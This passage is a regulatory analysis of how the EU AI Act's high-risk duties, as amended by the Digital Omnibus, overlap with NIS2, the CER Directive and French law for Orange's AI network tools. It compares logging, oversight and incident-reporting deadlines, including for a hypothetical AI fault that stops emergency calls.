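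## Overlap with NIS2 and Orange's preparations

Orange has to secure its networks under NIS2 whether or not they contain AI. If one of its network systems were high-risk, the AI Act's duties would also apply. The two laws overlap heavily on cybersecurity, partly on incident reporting, and hardly at all on human oversight, where a network that repairs itself would need the most new work.

### The duties compared

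The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 but barely changed their content. Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15 of the AI Act, which contain most of the technical requirements, are unchanged in the final text from the Council of the EU.

| Duty | AI Act, for a high-risk system | NIS2, for the operator | What Orange could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9: control each system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout its life | Article 21: control risks to networks and information systems | The process, but not the analysis of harm to people |
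| Cybersecurity | Article 15: resist attacks, including attacks on training data and models | Article 21: incident handling, backups, supplier security, access control and encryption | Most of it, with added tests for attacks specific to AI |
| Logging | Article 12: record events automatically | No separate logging duty in Article 21 | Security logs, if they show what the AI did |
| Human oversight | Article 14: let people understand, override and stop the system | No equivalent | Very little |
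| Incident reports | Article 73: the provider reports serious incidents | Article 23: the operator reports significant incidents | Much of the investigation |

Orange could run both risk assessments through one process, because Article 9(10) allows a company with risk management duties under other EU law to combine them. For NIS2, Orange has to consider how a fault could interrupt the network and how quickly it could restore service. Under Article 9, the provider of an AI system also has to work out who could be hurt in the meantime, test the system against metrics set in advance, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

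Makers of regulated products will get more help with such overlaps than network operators will. Under the Council of the EU's text, the Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI Act's duties with those of product law. It must also specify which AI Act requirements can be limited because product law already gives the same protection. Both measures apply only to AI in products covered by Annex I, and the Omnibus contains nothing similar for NIS2.

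Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products, also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but not the parts on accuracy and robustness. This should help suppliers that sell network software. It probably won't help Orange with a tool it builds only for itself, because the Cyber Resilience Act applies to products on the market.

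Orange probably keeps plenty of logs already, but the AI Act requires logs for a different purpose. A security log might record who gained access to a server. Article 12 logs have to help people spot situations in which the AI system could become dangerous, so a repair system would need to record the changes it made and presumably the data that prompted them. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Orange's cloud and data centre businesses are better prepared because a 2024 Commission regulation under NIS2 sets detailed logging rules for such companies but not for telecom networks.

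Human oversight will be harder. Arcep observed that AI systems' decisions come without explanations by default, and concluded that the models used in telecom networks need to become more transparent. An engineer also cannot usefully supervise a system that changes settings faster than anyone can read them. Under Article 14, the degree of oversight depends on the system's risk and autonomy, so a person does not have to approve every change. Orange might limit what the system can change on its own, make it undo changes that cause errors, and give engineers a reliable way to switch it off.

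NIS2 also has no counterpart to Article 10, which sets quality standards for training and test data. Meeting those standards could take a lot of work. Companies told Arcep that network data often needs extensive cleaning before they can use it, and that poor data could delay AI tools. Arcep reported that the software that checks photographs of fibre connections was about 50% reliable after training on ten images, and gave satisfactory results only after training on more than a thousand.

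### Special rules for critical infrastructure

Under Article 43(2), the provider of a system covered by Annex III, point 2 assesses it without an outside body. The Council of the EU confirms in Recital 43 of the Omnibus that, within Annex III, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems. Self-assessment saves time and money, but an authority might not examine a network system until something has gone wrong.

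Providers register most other high-risk systems in Annex III in an EU database, but under Article 49(5) they register those in point 2 nationally, presumably to avoid publishing details of critical infrastructure. Article 49(2), which covers systems that a provider considers exempt under Article 6(3), makes no exception for point 2. Oddly, on a literal reading, an exempt network tool therefore goes into the EU database while a high-risk one does not.

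Deployers of point 2 systems also do not have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. Article 27 requires such an assessment from private companies that provide public services, which could otherwise have included a telecom operator. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows the exception in Article 27(1) and Omnibus amendments only to paragraphs 4 and 5. The provider must still consider fundamental rights in its risk management under Article 9.

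Supervision also stays national. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power to supervise many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer, but Article 75(1) excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III. If Orange bought a network agent from a company that also trained the agent's language model, a national authority would supervise the agent.

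### An AI fault that stops emergency calls

Suppose an AI repair system built by Orange spreads a faulty change through the servers that handle emergency calls, and callers cannot get through for several hours. The system would probably not be high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. If a court applied the failure test and decided that it was, Orange would face two sets of deadlines, one as provider and one as network operator.

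| Deadline | NIS2 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Early warning | |
| 2 days | | Report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 72 hours | Fuller notification with a first assessment | |
| 10 days | | Report a death |
| 15 days | | Report other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health |
| One month after the 72-hour notification | Final report, including the likely cause | |

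NIS2 clearly applies. It defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability of a service, even without an attacker. Losing emergency calls for hours is a severe disruption. Orange would have to send its early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident.

The two-day deadline in the AI Act probably would not apply, because a disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a disruption as serious if it might pose an imminent threat to life, which this one does. Its examples of irreversible disruption include infrastructure that has to be rebuilt, records that nobody can restore, and a cable landing station that would take years to replace. This outage, like the one in June 2021, ends when engineers repair the servers.

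Orange might have nothing to report under the AI Act if the outage covered the whole country but nobody could show that it had injured anyone. A death would have to be reported even if the outage caused it only indirectly. The European Commission counts an AI fault as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. Its examples include a faulty image analysis that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The same reasoning would apply to a patient who died because nobody could call an ambulance.

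The Act counts indirect harm in incident reporting, although the Commission's draft guidelines largely leave it out when classifying a system. Orange would find it hard to know whether it had to report, because hospitals and ambulance services, not Orange, know what happened to the patients. The ten-day reporting period starts only when Orange becomes aware of the incident.

Article 73(9) may remove much of the duplication. If the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The article does not list the equivalent laws, but NIS2 is an obvious candidate because it covers the same outage and has a shorter first deadline. However, a NIS2 report is mainly about the service, not the people hurt. In paragraph 17 of its incident guidance, the Commission also treats a severe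 disruption that a provider has reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act if AI caused it and it is irreversible. This is in some tension with the reduced reporting duty in Article 73(9).

The relief is also limited to the provider. If Orange had bought the repair system, it would have to tell its supplier about the incident immediately, and the supplier would have to report it. Orange's own NIS2 duties would not obviously excuse the supplier from reporting.

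Article 73(6) of the AI Act could also complicate repairs. It requires a provider investigating a serious incident to inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's list of relevant alterations includes software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. An operator trying to restore emergency calls will want to update software and change configurations immediately. The restriction applies to investigations, so it should not prevent an urgent repair, but Orange would be wise to prepare a way to preserve the faulty version and its logs before making one.

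If the system is not high-risk, none of the AI Act deadlines in the table apply, and the NIS2 deadlines stay the same. The cybersecurity authority would still learn from the final report that AI was the likely cause. But the preparation that the AI Act requires beforehand would be missing, including logs designed to show what the AI did and a tested way to stop it.

The European Commission published the incident guidance for consultation on 26 September 2025 and asked how it should fit with other reporting regimes. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, but the classification rules for Annex III start only in December 2027, so the article will not cover any network systems until then.

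### The CER Directive and French law

The CER Directive should not add a third report, because its Article 8 exemption for digital infrastructure also covers incident notification. Governments still have to identify the critical entities in the sector.

France is late with both directives. It should have transposed NIS2 by 17 October 2024, and the delay has brought it before the EU's Court of Justice, according to *Cybersécurité* (2026), a report by the French parliamentary television channel LCP. The National Assembly approved the bill on 17 November 2026 by 464 votes to 64, but the two houses of parliament still had to agree on a common text. LCP reported that the number of organisations with stricter cybersecurity duties would rise from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000.

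The same bill transposes the CER Directive. Senators Canévet, Chaize and Saury describe that part as an update of France's existing scheme for protecting activities of vital importance. Until the bill becomes law, France lacks the new legal basis for identifying critical entities. The draft guidelines count only systems at critical entities as high-risk, so Orange's French networks might have no high-risk systems under point 2 until France designates its critical entities, unless a designation under the older scheme is sufficient.

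The timing of NIS2 complicates any plan to build AI Act compliance on top of it. Musset (2026) reported in *Les députés adoptent de nouvelles règles pour des milliers d'organisations* that organisations would comply gradually, with a target of the end of 2028. That is a year after the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. The gap matters less for Orange than for a newly regulated company, because French telecom operators already had security duties before NIS2.

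The bill could also make outages and attacks more public. According to Loupia's *Projet de loi NIS 2* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI could order a telecom operator to tell its customers about a cyberattack, or could tell the public itself. The power she describes concerns attacks, so it might not cover an accidental AI fault.

### The industry's complaints about overlap

Connect Europe and GSMA complained in October 2025 that different laws make operators report the same incident to different authorities, with different thresholds and procedures. They asked for a single entry point in each member state, where one notification would reach every authority concerned. They wanted follow-up questions to go through it too, saying that these take staff away from dealing with the incident.

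The associations also asked the EU to treat compliance with NIS2 as sufficient wherever another law imposes security requirements on the same company. They gave a persuasive example from telecom law. NIS2 replaced the security rules in Articles 40 and 41 of the European Electronic Communications Code, but the associations wanted the Commission to make sure that governments had repealed the national versions. Otherwise, an operator could have to follow both an old rule and its replacement.

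Orange itself has made a similar but much more general request, asking in its 2024 manifesto for full harmonisation of cybersecurity rules. The detailed proposals on reporting came from the associations.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single EU entry point for incident reports under several laws, including NIS2 and the CER Directive. Legislators have been less sympathetic on the substance of the AI Act, arguing in Recital 37 of the Omnibus that the Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness, and so complements product law without duplicating it.

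That reply also applies to much of NIS2. The comparison of duties supports the associations on incident reports, where two authorities could each investigate the same outage. It gives them less support on risk management and almost none on human oversight. Without cost figures from the associations, it is hard to say how much a single entry point would save.

### When Orange is provider and when deployer

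Orange counts as the provider of a tool it builds even if only its own engineers use it. Within the group, the parent company could be the provider of a tool and a national subsidiary its deployer.

Many network tools are partly bought and partly built by the operator. Arcep found that equipment makers often need operators' data to develop their models, and that the models usually undergo further training at the operator. The operator's data and strategy then influence how the model performs. Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Training that the supplier planned and assessed in advance should not transfer these duties to Orange, but retraining the model in a way the supplier had not foreseen might.

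The Omnibus now requires the original supplier to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious supplier could include that restriction in every contract. If Orange then connected a traffic tool to a data centre's fire protection, it could become the provider of a high-risk system without the documents it needed to prove compliance.

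When Orange builds a high-risk system from other companies' components, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with those companies on the information and technical access they will provide. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. Companies that publish free and open-source tools are exempt from the duty, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

Arcep reported that operators expect their suppliers to take care of compliance. That expectation is reasonable for equipment that operators buy and use as instructed, but Article 26 still requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to intervene.

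### What Orange has done

Orange set up an ethics council for data and AI in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act. This was an early and documented step, but the council only advises on principles. Its existence is therefore weak evidence of compliance with the Act, which depends on the purpose and records of individual systems.

The 2024 manifesto is even weaker evidence. It describes Orange's use of AI in general terms and does not specify which systems Orange built, which it bought, or whether it has classified any of them.

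Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has required providers and deployers to address their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the risk level of their systems. The Omnibus softened the wording, so companies must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. A training programme at Orange would therefore not be purely voluntary, since it would help the company meet this duty.

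Arcep also mentions the GSMA's *Responsible AI Maturity Roadmap*, a self-assessment tool that covers an operator's strategy, organisation, technical controls, suppliers and change management. Arcep does not report which operators use it. A good score could indicate that a company has sensible management arrangements, but not whether a particular battery monitor or repair system is high-risk.

An inventory of AI systems would be much better evidence of readiness. For each network system, it would need to record the intended purpose, the provider, the countries of use and the consequences of failure. It should extend beyond the network, because AI used in recruitment is separately classed as high-risk under point 4 of Annex III. Orange will also need the date each system first went into service, to show which systems the grace period covers, and a record of later design changes that could end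 that protection.
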